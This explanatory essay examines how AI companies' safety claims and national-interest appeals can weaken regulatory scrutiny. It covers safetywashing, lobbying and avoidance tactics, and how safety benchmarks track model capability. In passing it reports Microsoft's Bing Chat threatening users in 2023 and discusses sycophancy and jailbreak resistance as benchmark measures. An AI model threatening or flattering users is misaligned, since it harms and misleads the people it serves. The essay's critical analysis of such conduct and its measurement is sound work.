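# How AI companies' safety claims and national-interest appeals can reduce scrutiny while they scale

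## How safety claims and national-interest appeals can reduce scrutiny

Companies that build the most capable AI models ask governments, investors and the public for a great deal of trust. They usually justify this with a safety claim, that the company knows how dangerous the technology could be and handles it with care. They also appeal to the national interest, arguing that the country's security, economy or standing against a rival requires a policy that favours AI companies. Both arguments may be true, but either can reduce scrutiny, meaning outside examination that can have consequences, whether it comes from regulators, courts, legislators, evaluators, investors or the press.

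### Frontier models and scaling

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can write, program, translate and analyse images, among other things. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, developers build them in stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections when it makes mistakes. Developers then refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers, and add filters, tools and an interface. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

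Scaling means making models more capable by using more computing power, data and money. According to the *Trends in AI* dashboard, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold. At that rate, a developer that spends $300 million on training this year will need about $1 billion next year and more than $3.6 billion the year after. Delays are expensive for such a company, and public goodwill is valuable. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors that then do the same, could speed up growth further.

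Lawmakers need a more precise definition of a frontier model than "most capable". *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines it as a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and places the heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* instead uses a threshold that changes over time, counting a model if it ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a leading model that barely meets California's fixed threshold will have successors trained with 25 times as much compute two years later, so a state agency must review the definition every year.

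The best-known American developers are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini, made by its Google DeepMind laboratory), Meta and xAI. DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France compete with them. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded these companies on safety. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades are one campaigning group's judgement, but they show that a company can accurately be called "the safest of the leading companies" and still have a mediocre mark.

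### Where scrutiny comes from

Most of what outsiders know about frontier models comes from the companies themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that public knowledge of how developers build, test and safeguard their most advanced models is limited, particularly for systems that companies use only internally, though it also says that some secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets. According to the report, risk management is still largely voluntary. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that the law does not require a company to make. Companies make many of these promises in safety frameworks, which are their own policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. A framework may include a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if safeguards are inadequate. Some companies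 also publish a risk report, an assessment of the overall risk from their models and their reasons for proceeding.

Scrutiny requires someone outside the company who can check such documents and act on the findings. Legislators can provide this by making voluntary promises legally binding. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Brookings, a Washington think tank, described the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability with some means of enforcement. Congress could preempt state rules of this kind by passing a federal law that overrides them.

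Courts can impose penalties and force companies to disclose documents. Independent evaluators, outside organisations that test a company's models or review its safety claims, can find problems the company missed if it gives them enough access. Investors can withhold money or sue, but expectations about disclosure are unsettled. An April commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that the market rewards ambitious stories about AI for now, and that stricter disclosure standards will probably follow. Journalists cannot compel companies to do anything, but they can compare a company's statements with its record.

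### From greenwashing to safetywashing

Safetywashing means presenting a company, product or research result as safer, or more devoted to safety, than it is. The word comes from greenwashing, which the environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined in a 1986 essay. He criticized hotels for asking guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment when this also saved the hotels money on laundry.

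*Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) argues that companies and governments were both treating ethics as an easy alternative to regulation, and traces the term "ethics-washing" to a talk Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018. In one of Wagner's examples, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed at a conference panel how ethically the company behaved, but blamed the British government for DeepMind having received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. Wagner also criticized the European Commission for planning to base voluntary AI ethics guidelines on fundamental rights that were already law, instead of simply enforcing those rights.

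Wagner did not conclude that ethical commitments are worthless, and proposed six minimum criteria for taking one seriously:

- early and regular involvement of the people affected
- a mechanism for independent outside oversight
- openness about why the company took its decisions
- a stable list of standards, with reasons for choosing them
- no use of ethics as a substitute for fundamental rights
- a clear statement of how the commitment relates to the law, and of what happens when they conflict

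Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, also saw "ethics" being used to support deregulation and self-regulation, but warned against dismissing all ethical work on technology as a cover.

The term "safetywashing" reached a wider audience in AI safety circles in July 2022. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a short post on the forum LessWrong, proposed the name on the grounds that people can more easily avoid the practice once they can name it. The term was not entirely new, as a commenter recalled hearing it often while working on AI ethics in 2018. Adam Scholl replied that he had found little when searching for it before writing the post.

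Scholl's opening example is a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California that belongs to the oil company Chevron. Scholl wrote that Chevron spent little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements featuring it. Scholl had doubts about the book behind this claim, but a report from the time supports a good part of it. The Los Angeles Times' *Chevron Does* reported that in 1988 the company was running a campaign that cost $4.4 million a year. Only one of the six commercials was about the butterflies, so Chevron probably spent less on advertising the preserve than Scholl's contrast implies. The preserve was real, but the commercial did not tell viewers that Chevron had agreed that January to pay $1.5 million in penalties for illegally dumping pollutants into Santa Monica Bay from the refinery that housed the preserve. That information came out through a regulator, a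 legal fight and a newspaper. A Chevron manager answered that the lawsuit took nothing away from the good news, and pointed to $22 million of spending on storm-runoff facilities. An advertisement can therefore leave a wrong impression even when every statement in it is accurate.

*Safetywashing* also gives a less well-supported example from AI, a start-up that planned to train models to operate every kind of software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project did more harm than good, but admitted knowing nothing about it beyond its website.

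A similar post on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023 listed tactics a company might use. The company could concentrate on whichever approach to safety suits it, build a safety team that it shows off to journalists but gives little power, or spread the idea that people who worry about AI safety are cranks. It could also use "safety" to mean other qualities the public wants, such as a model being unbiased and not hateful. That last example is open to dispute, since making a model less hateful arguably makes it safer. Researchers still disagree about what a safe approach to AI would be, so a charge of safetywashing is harder to check than a claim about a refinery's discharge, which can be measured. The word can also easily become an insult for anyone whose approach the speaker dislikes. For both reasons, a charge of safetywashing needs as much evidence as the safety claim it disputes.

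*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a research paper with the same main title as Scholl's post, uses the word in a related sense, for benchmark scores that present general gains in capability as progress on safety. Safetywashing also differs from "AI washing", which *Criminally Overhyped* (Hodge, 2026) defines as exaggerating or inventing a company's development or use of AI. When the shoe company Allbirds announced a vague pivot to AI in April 2026, its share price rose by 600%. A scholar of corporate sustainability, writing in Fortune (2026), called this AI washing and extended the term to companies that gloss over risks. Keeping the terms separate is more useful, because AI washing overstates what a product can do, while safetywashing overstates how safe it is or how much its maker cares about safety. A company can do both at once by announcing that its model is so powerful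 that only unusual care has made it fit for release.

### The arguments, step by step

Put as premises and a conclusion, the safety argument runs as follows.

1. Careless development of frontier models could cause severe harm.
2. Our company develops them carefully.
3. A careful company needs little outside control, and rules would mostly get in its way.
4. So governments should trust us to proceed under our own policies.

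The danger of AI is by itself a reason for more scrutiny. People would conclude the opposite only if they accepted both the company's claim that it is careful and the idea that careful companies don't need to be checked. Few industries are excused from checks on those grounds. De, Lima and Zou (2026) note in *What is Safety?* that Anthropic has compared AI evaluations with the monitoring of nuclear power and the flight testing of aircraft. In both of those industries, a public authority can refuse permission to operate, even to firms with excellent records.

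The argument is stronger when it is about particular rules. Evidence on AI risks arrives slowly, and legislators who act early may entrench measures that do not work. A careful company can reasonably object to a bad rule, but it has to say which rule and what is wrong with it, rather than appeal to its own good character.

De and colleagues examined how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote about safety in 75 public documents, 25 from each company. The companies discussed responsibility throughout, spreading it across themselves, users and governments, but were vague about who would answer for actual harm. Anthropic wanted regulation to be as "surgical" as possible, and Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law. The researchers conclude that such language presents companies as stewards while limiting outside oversight. Their interpretive analysis can show what the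 companies asked for, but not whether any legislator granted it. In the same documents, the companies also supported mandatory transparency and third-party evaluation, which is hard to explain as simple evasion.

The national-interest argument has a different structure.

1. A rival country is racing to build the same technology.
2. Our country would be worse off if the rival led.
3. The proposed rule would slow our companies enough to change who leads.
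4. The damage from losing the lead would exceed the harm that the rule prevents.
5. So legislators should not slow us down.

In the United States the rival is usually China, and the argument has figured in AI lawmaking since 2017. Listeners tend to focus on whether the rival is racing and how bad its victory would be. The conclusion can be wrong even if both points are right, because it also depends on how much a given rule would hinder a company. Publishing a safety framework takes some staff time, while a ban on large training runs could stop a company's main work altogether. Someone who uses the same appeal against both measures still has to make the case against each one.

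Safety claims and national-interest appeals are strongest together. Somebody will build very powerful AI, the reasoning goes, and whoever leads will shape what happens. If a careful company does not lead, a careless or hostile one will. By this reasoning, safety becomes a reason for the careful company to build larger models faster, and anything that slows it down is dangerous.

Anthropic openly makes a safety argument for building frontier AI in *Claude's Constitution*, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the ground to less careful ones, and it calls this position a "calculated bet." It adds that commercial success is central to its mission because it funds research on frontier models and brings influence over policy and industry norms.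 The passage does not name any rival country.

This is a serious argument that people can make in good faith, but it has some problems. It depends heavily on the assumption that powerful AI will be developed regardless, and each company that acts on that assumption makes it slightly more true. It also compares a company only with its competitors, so the bet could be sound even if every company at the frontier, including the most careful, were taking unacceptable risks. And several companies can each claim to be the careful one that has to win, though at most one of them can be right.

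The bet gives a careful company a reason to be at the frontier, but it doesn't justify exempting that company from rules that also bind its competitors, because a shared rule doesn't put it at a disadvantage against them. Domestic law may not reach foreign competitors, however, so companies that appeal to the national interest can point to a rival that the rule wouldn't bind.

### Sincerity and effect

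Safety claims and national-interest appeals can reduce scrutiny even when the people making them are sincere. Scholl thought that the hotel towel signs probably help the environment a little and that some of the people who put them up care about it. An AI company's staff may likewise believe everything in its safety framework. If a legislator reads the framework and drops a bill that would have let outsiders check it, scrutiny falls by the same amount whether or not the staff believe what they wrote. Motives are also very hard to establish from outside, and people readily believe what suits their employer.

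The same goes for the opposite accusation, that companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to win rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which rules serve the firms they are meant to govern. A company's motives don't determine whether its warning is correct, and even a sincere, well-founded warning can lead to a law that protects incumbents. It is more useful to ask what evidence supports the warning and what it would lead to.

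A company's motives still help somewhat to predict its future conduct. The best evidence of those motives is an action that the company would not consider worthwhile without them. For example, letting an evaluator publish findings without needing the company's approval is stronger evidence than publishing a statement of values.

California's legislators wrote a similar view into SB 53, which prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models. The law exempts a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

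Anyone judging a company's safety or national-interest claim can first identify what the company is using it to obtain, then check whether the evidence supports it, and then whether the company's conduct and lobbying match its words. If the claim fails, they can decide how to respond.

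## Identifying what a claim is used to obtain

The first check is to write one plain sentence that names the claim, the request that depends on it, and the scrutiny the listener would give up by agreeing. For example, Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), written while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, is long and technical, but its main request fits in one sentence: because tests of AI risk are immature, legislators should leave the details of testing to voluntary codes. A company that tested badly would then be breaking only a voluntary commitment.

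Some safety statements contain no request to a government. A company that publishes test results with a new model may only want customers to buy it.

### How companies word their requests

Companies that want a voluntary standard instead of a law usually mention "codes of conduct", "best practices" or "collaboration". Google recommended codes of conduct for setting test methods and thresholds, and wanted rules for labelling AI-generated content to stay voluntary because the technology was still experimental. A code can also fill in the details of a binding duty, so it helps to check what happens to a company that ignores it.

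Companies that want delay call a rule "premature" or "hasty", call the science "nascent", or point to missing evidence. Google said in its *Consultation on the inception impact assessment for adapting liability rules* that it had "yet to see real-world evidence" of problems that would justify changing European liability law. A listener can ask what evidence would be enough, who will collect it and by when, because the delay is open-ended if nobody can answer.

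Someone who wants an exemption will say that a product is "low-risk" or "out of scope", or that rules should be "proportionate". Google's *Responsible Development And Use of Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (2025) covers techniques, such as encryption, that limit who can see data while a company uses it. Google proposed that data processed this way could be exempt from some of the requests people can make about their own data, and that regulators should consider lower fines for companies that use the techniques. It attached conditions, including keeping records that regulators could inspect, and warned that the techniques should not be a "blank check".

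In the same paper, Google asked governments to fund research on privacy technologies and to favour these technologies in procurement, adding that countries encouraging them would gain a competitive advantage. Companies tend to describe such public money and contracts as "investment", "incentives" or "partnership". National-interest appeals often accompany these requests, but they can also support a change in the law. Responding to a British consultation on copyright, Google (2025) said that "pro-growth" reforms would help the country become a leader in AI investment.

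Advocates of federal preemption usually call it "one national standard" and present it as the fix for a "patchwork" of state laws. Companies that face many conflicting rules have a real complaint. But a federal law that overrides state duties can replace them with strong duties, weak ones or none, so anyone asked to support preemption needs to see the replacement before agreeing. Advocates often add that the patchwork helps China, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

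### Avoidance and change

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) sorts companies' responses to laws they dislike using a framework from the legal scholar Tim Wu. Wu's *When Code Isn't Law* (2003) treats a law as a cost to the people it restricts. The expected cost of breaking a law is roughly the chance of punishment multiplied by the size of the penalty. A group can use a mechanism of avoidance, which lowers the chance of punishment without changing the law, or a mechanism of change, mainly lobbying or litigation, to soften or block the law.

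Wu's example of change is the American dietary supplement industry. After several deaths in the early 1990s, the Food and Drug Administration proposed to regulate supplements the way it regulates drugs. The industry paid for a lobbying campaign, and Congress limited the agency's authority instead.

Wu describes two forms of avoidance. Drivers who buy a radar detector still break the speed limit but are less likely to be punished, which he calls evasion. A taxpayer who cannot deduct a gift to her son, and so disguises it as a complicated loan, may break no law but still defeats the law's purpose. Wu borrows the word "avoision" for this. His main case is music file-sharing. Copyright holders had long enforced their rights against the few businesses able to distribute copies on a large scale, so programmers designed networks that needed no such business, which left copyright holders with millions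 of individual users to pursue.

Lobbying usually requires a group to organise, but a few engineers can build a way around a law by themselves, so a regulator who looks only at lobbying records will miss a lot of avoidance.

Wu thought of computer code as a means of avoidance. Yew and Judge argue that technical measures can also be mechanisms of change, because a company can cite them to argue that legislators need not act. They class encryption, decentralised training and artificially generated data as avoidance, and open-source releases, evaluations and alignment techniques (methods of making a model behave as its developers intend) as change. In an example of change, Google asked the EU in 2021 to keep open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final law exempts it unless it forms part of a high-risk system.

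### Google's privacy argument

Yew and Judge's example of avoidance through decentralised training concerns federated learning, which trains a model without collecting the data in one place. The company sends the model to users' phones, and each phone trains it a little on the data stored there. The phones send back only the resulting adjustments, which the company combines.

The 2021 draft of the AI Act set requirements for training datasets and gave authorities direct access to them. Yew and Judge report that Google, in its response to the consultation, urged the EU to prioritize privacy technologies. Google said that some systems using these technologies could not "demonstrate compliance with dataset requirements" or open their datasets to inspection. Foo (2020) reported for Reuters that Google had earlier made a similar argument to the European Commission, saying that mandatory requirements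 for training data would clash with privacy and copyright law.

Google was right that a company cannot hand over data it does not hold, but the authorities still need some way to check what it built. They could, for example, test the finished model on data they choose, or require inspectable datasets for the most sensitive uses. The EU's final law has no explicit exemption for privacy technologies, although companies can cite business interests and trade secrets to limit what they reveal about their datasets.

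The example also shows that Wu's two categories overlap. Training a model in a way that puts the data beyond a regulator's reach is avoidance, but writing to the Commission about it is ordinary lobbying.

Privacy objections can be sound, and some are specific enough for outsiders to test. The Next Web's *Google's top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU its data-sharing plan can be reversed in two hours* reports one such objection, to a proposal to make Google share search data with its rivals. Other researchers can check whether the anonymisation fails that quickly. They can also compare the warning with Google's 2025 request for lighter rules on data with a low risk of re-identification, in which it called "irreversible and permanent" anonymisation a "remote and theoretical standard". The two positions are compatible, since data that can be re-identified in two hours is not low-risk.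 But a regulator could fairly ask Google to name one standard of anonymity and apply it both to data it wants to use and to data it would rather not share.

### Evaluations as a reason to wait

Evaluations test what a model can do or how it behaves. Many safety frameworks depend on them because companies promise stronger safeguards if a model reaches a given level of capability.

Yew and Judge quote two companies that gave the immaturity of these tests as a reason for restraint. Responding to a request for comment in 2023, OpenAI called evaluation practices "nascent" and suggested that governments work on maturing them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2024 that the nascency of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". He was writing about SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed.

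The same companies describe evaluations with more confidence in their own frameworks. Anthropic writes that they provide "strong evidence" about a model's skills, and OpenAI calls for evaluations that are "science-backed". Yew and Judge see a loop in which evaluations look rigorous enough to justify voluntary commitments but too immature for binding rules, and research to improve them then makes the voluntary system look more respectable. Companies also pay for part of that research, and the British government's AI Security Institute often does not publish its findings.

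The two descriptions do not strictly contradict each other. A company can rewrite its framework in weeks when a test turns out to be bad, whereas a legislature may need years to amend a statute. The quotations also come from different years, and the tests may have improved by 2025, the date of the framework passages. But if they have improved enough to explain the difference, the reason for waiting has weakened too, and the companies should say so. If the tests are still too weak to base a law on, they are also weak grounds for telling the public that a model is safe to release.

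### Who answers for harm

Requests about liability are easy to miss because they sound like modesty. De and colleagues looked for this kind of language in 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched the sites for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and removed irrelevant pages. The collection, finished by July 2025, had 38 blog-style updates, 28 opinion pieces and nine help or research documents. Two of the researchers developed labels on sample documents, and one then applied them to the whole collection. The team also looked for what the companies had left out.

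The companies spread responsibility for preventing harm widely. Google, for instance, discussed users who trust a system too much or ignore safety guidance, and Anthropic urged governments to act promptly on AI policy. But the companies' documents were vague about accountability, the duty to explain and answer for harm that has happened. A reader who sees safety described as a "shared responsibility" should therefore ask who would be held accountable if something went wrong.

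Meta (2023) said in its comments on the EU's AI Act that the user of a generative product, who knows the product's audience best, should be responsible for adequate safeguards. "User" seems to mean a business that builds on the model rather than a member of the public, but either way the duty moves away from the developer.

The study also found statements that are hard to explain as simple evasion. Google wrote that self-regulation and co-regulation work best in the vast majority of cases, but also that it would be "undemocratic" to leave some uses with transformational effects to companies alone.

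De and colleagues acknowledge that their readings do not generalise, and that public documents cannot show what the companies do internally. They also chose the documents by Google search rank and support their findings with quotations rather than counts. The study is good evidence that official documents use this language, but weak evidence of how common it is.

### The dispute over waiting for evidence

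Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, compare calls to wait for better evidence on AI with the "deny and delay" campaigns of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They print three quotations without names and invite readers to guess the speakers, who are a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, Fred Singer arguing against climate action in 1990, and a group of members of Congress writing about AI regulation in 2024. The quotations do sound alike, but that doesn't make the members of Congress wrong, since people also ask for evidence when there is little of it.

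The comparison works better on the question of who holds the evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the harm done by suppressing independent tobacco research, and draws a lesson about outside verification from the energy industry's internal documents on climate risk. It also counts simulations, adversarial testing and historical experience as evidence, alongside observed harm. AI companies likewise know things that outsiders do not. Casper and colleagues recall that when Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Waiting does not give outsiders more evidence if companies can withhold it.

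Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, for example, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information. They list 15 measures, including model registration, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine fully in place and five partly in place. The United States had one fully in place, a national AI safety institute, and proposals there would have partly covered two more. SB 53 has since closed some of these gaps in California.

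People who want to wait have a good argument that legislators can write a bad test into law. Google said in 2023 that if the EU had written specific tools for measuring capabilities into the AI Act, those tools would already have been out of date. Research that Casper and colleagues cite supports this concern. Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks mostly reflect a model's general capability, so a law that demanded a minimum score on such a benchmark would reward companies for building more capable models.

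Seventeen researchers made a more moderate case in a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, asking for a high standard of evidence when a policy is "highly committal". Casper and colleagues object that five of the seventeen had company ties that the article did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't refute it. The high standard also wouldn't apply to most process rules, which commit a government to rather little.

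Google went further and opposed mandatory testing by outsiders, citing a shortage of qualified testers, the risk to trade secrets and the danger that published weaknesses would help attackers. These problems are real, and greater than the burden of registering a model, which Casper and colleagues reasonably call negligible. To address secrecy, they propose giving the authorities full documents and the public redacted ones. That would address much of the risk from publication, but not the shortage of testers.

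The immaturity of the science is thus a strong objection to a law that names a particular test and pass mark, but a poor one to a law that requires a company to report which tests it ran and what it found.

### Techniques that protect people and weaken regulation

A technique can protect people and still weaken regulation. Yew and Judge do not claim that the technologies they discuss are ineffective, or that companies necessarily misdescribe them. In 2018, for example, Google and Mastercard made a deal to find out whether people who saw an advertisement online later bought the product in a shop. They used a form of encryption that lets two parties find the matches between their records without showing each other the rest. This protected customers by keeping their details hidden from the other company, but it also let Google learn more about what people buy, and supported an argument that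 the encrypted records were no longer personal data and so fell outside privacy law.

Federated learning may be good for privacy even if Google also hoped to avoid a rule on datasets. An evaluation may measure a real danger even if its developer wants it to stay voluntary.

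## Testing whether a safety score measures safety or scale

Companies often support safety claims with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for marking the answers. A model can do better on some safety benchmarks just by being larger. TruthfulQA, for example, has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. A model trained with more computing power has learned more facts and repeats fewer of these misconceptions, even if its developer has done no safety work. The company can then cite an accurate score to present a larger model as progress on safety.

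In a 2024 paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Ren and colleagues measured how common this is. Nine of the twelve authors belonged to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that in November 2026 organised a public statement disputing that Anthropic is a safe company. The centre has strong views on which safety research deserves funding, and Ren and colleagues argue for them in the paper. But they also published their code and full results, which other researchers have since reused.

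### How the method works

Ren and colleagues studied 27 base models, which had only been through pre-training, and 26 chat models, which developers had then trained to follow instructions. Anyone can download these models, which come from families such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The analysis had five steps.

1. They collected every model's scores on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense. The scores form a matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark.
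2. They normalised each column so that it had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Otherwise a benchmark with widely spread scores would count for more than the others.
3. They calculated the first principal component. This is the set of weights, one per benchmark, that makes the models' weighted totals differ from one another as much as possible. A model's weighted total is its capability score.
4. They scored the same models on safety benchmarks, reversing the scale where necessary so that a higher number always meant safer.
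5. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and each set of safety scores, which they call the capabilities correlation. They did the same with training compute, the number of computing operations that went into training each model, to get a compute correlation.

The capability score is w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂, where z is a model's normalised score on a benchmark and w is that benchmark's weight. Among the chat models, Mixtral 8x22B scored highest, at 4.85, and the smallest Qwen model scored lowest, at −7.56. Where a developer had not published a model's training compute, the researchers estimated it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training text. They had compute figures for 21 of the 26 chat models.

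The first component captured 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' capability scores and 78.3% in the base models'. Most of the differences between models on twelve varied tests therefore lie along a single scale. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed newer benchmarks and again found one large component, plus a much smaller one for models that are good at using tools but weak at vision and mathematics.

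Spearman correlation compares two rankings and ignores the size of the gaps between scores. If there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5 on a safety test. The differences are 0, 0, 1, −1 and 0, so their squares add up to 2. That gives ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9, which Ren and colleagues would print as 90%. It does not mean that capability accounts for 90% of the safety score, only that the two rankings nearly match. Identical rankings give 1, exactly opposite ones give −1, and a value near 0 means that knowing one ranking hardly helps to predict the other.

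Five models are far too few for a real study. Of the 120 orders in which they can finish, five give a correlation of at least 0.9, so a meaningless test would produce a correlation that high about once in 24 tries. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Safety, or Just Capability?* with benchmarks for agents, AI systems that act by using tools. Among seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was +0.02.

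### Which tests follow capability

Ren and colleagues used two comparisons to decide what counts as a high correlation. Scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of 81.5%, and the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They treated anything below 40% as low, which is a convention rather than a calculated threshold. By their count, around half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. These are some of their results for chat models.

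| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people would prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% | 61.5% |
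| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated attacks on its safeguards | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's view | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Researchers use MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena to measure alignment with human preferences. In MT-Bench, a language model grades another model's answers in 80 conversations. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. People like competent answers, so a more capable model scores higher on both. A company that reports such a gain as better "alignment" has shown only that its product is more useful.

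A negative correlation means that more capable models scored as less safe. WMDP tests for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and more of that knowledge gives a lower safety score. A model that knows more biology generally knows more dangerous biology too. The more capable chat models were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. No company could present scaling as safety progress on these tests, and a very capable model that did well on one would have gone against the trend.

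A negative correlation between capability and safety scores can make a weak model look safe, however. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. The safest of their 18 models by this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, which had the second-lowest score on a test of graduate-level science. Ren and colleagues treat strongly negative benchmarks as hard to use for safetywashing. This is true for frontier developers, but the seller of a small model could still present its failure to complete harmful tasks as evidence that it is cautious.

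The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the sum of two parts:

average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here c is the model's stated confidence and p is the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Only the first part measures calibration. A model that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time. The first part is therefore 0 for both. The second part is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, so the more knowledgeable model gets the lower, better score. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between Brier scores and plain accuracy on a broad knowledge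 test. When they used only the calibration part, the correlation fell to 20.1%.

### Objections to the method

A safety property can matter even when the correlation is high. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patient records wants fewer factual errors, whatever caused the improvement. But a company cannot cite the gain as evidence of special care if it would have come from scaling anyway. Ren and colleagues also advise safety researchers to leave such problems to the people who make models more capable. That advice is sensible only if the correlation lasts, and it may not. Larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they had picked up more human misconceptions, and the trend reversed only at greater scale.

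A low correlation with capability doesn't make a test good either. Tossing a coin for each model would produce scores unrelated to capability. R-Judge, another benchmark in the study by Wang and colleagues, tests whether a model can judge if records of an agent's actions are safe. The share of harmless records that a model correctly calls harmless had a correlation of only 0.16 with general knowledge, but a model that called every record harmless would get full marks on that measure. On the benchmark's official score, a model that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.69. That would put it ahead of five of the 21 models tested, even though those five could tell some safe and unsafe records apart.

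Even safety benchmarks that are not closely tied to capability do not form a single measure of "safety". *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data on such benchmarks and found that many were weakly correlated with one another. Only the three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, were clearly correlated. A company that picks one good result from such a set has therefore shown very little about how its model performs on the other benchmarks.

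A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the authors' own summary of the paper, pointed out that newer models are more capable and have probably had more safety work as well. A correlation between capability and safety scores could therefore reflect the safety work. The commenter added that someone could lower a benchmark's correlation with capability by choosing models with extra safety measures. One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations do not show cause and may not hold for later models, but defended them as a starting point.

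Base models have not yet been through the later training in which developers do much of their safety work, but their scores on TruthfulQA and MT-Bench still had correlations with capability of 69.7% and 64.2%. Safety training is therefore unlikely to explain most of the pattern on those two tests. The results for bias were much less stable. On the ambiguous questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, the correlation was +30.8% for base models and −37.3% for chat models.

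Another commenter pointed out that a rank correlation doesn't measure how much a score changes. If five models score 90.1, 90.2, 90.3, 90.4 and 90.5 in order of capability, the correlation between capability and score is perfect, but the difference is too small to be worth advertising. The co-author accepted that the paper could have explained this better.

Testing a wide range of models can also raise the correlation. Ren and colleagues tested models from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, and almost any test will rank models that far apart in size in the same order. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between newer capability benchmarks and notes that a wide span of release dates raises such figures. The 2024 results are therefore better evidence for comparing small models with large ones than for comparing two frontier models released in the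 same month.

### Newer models

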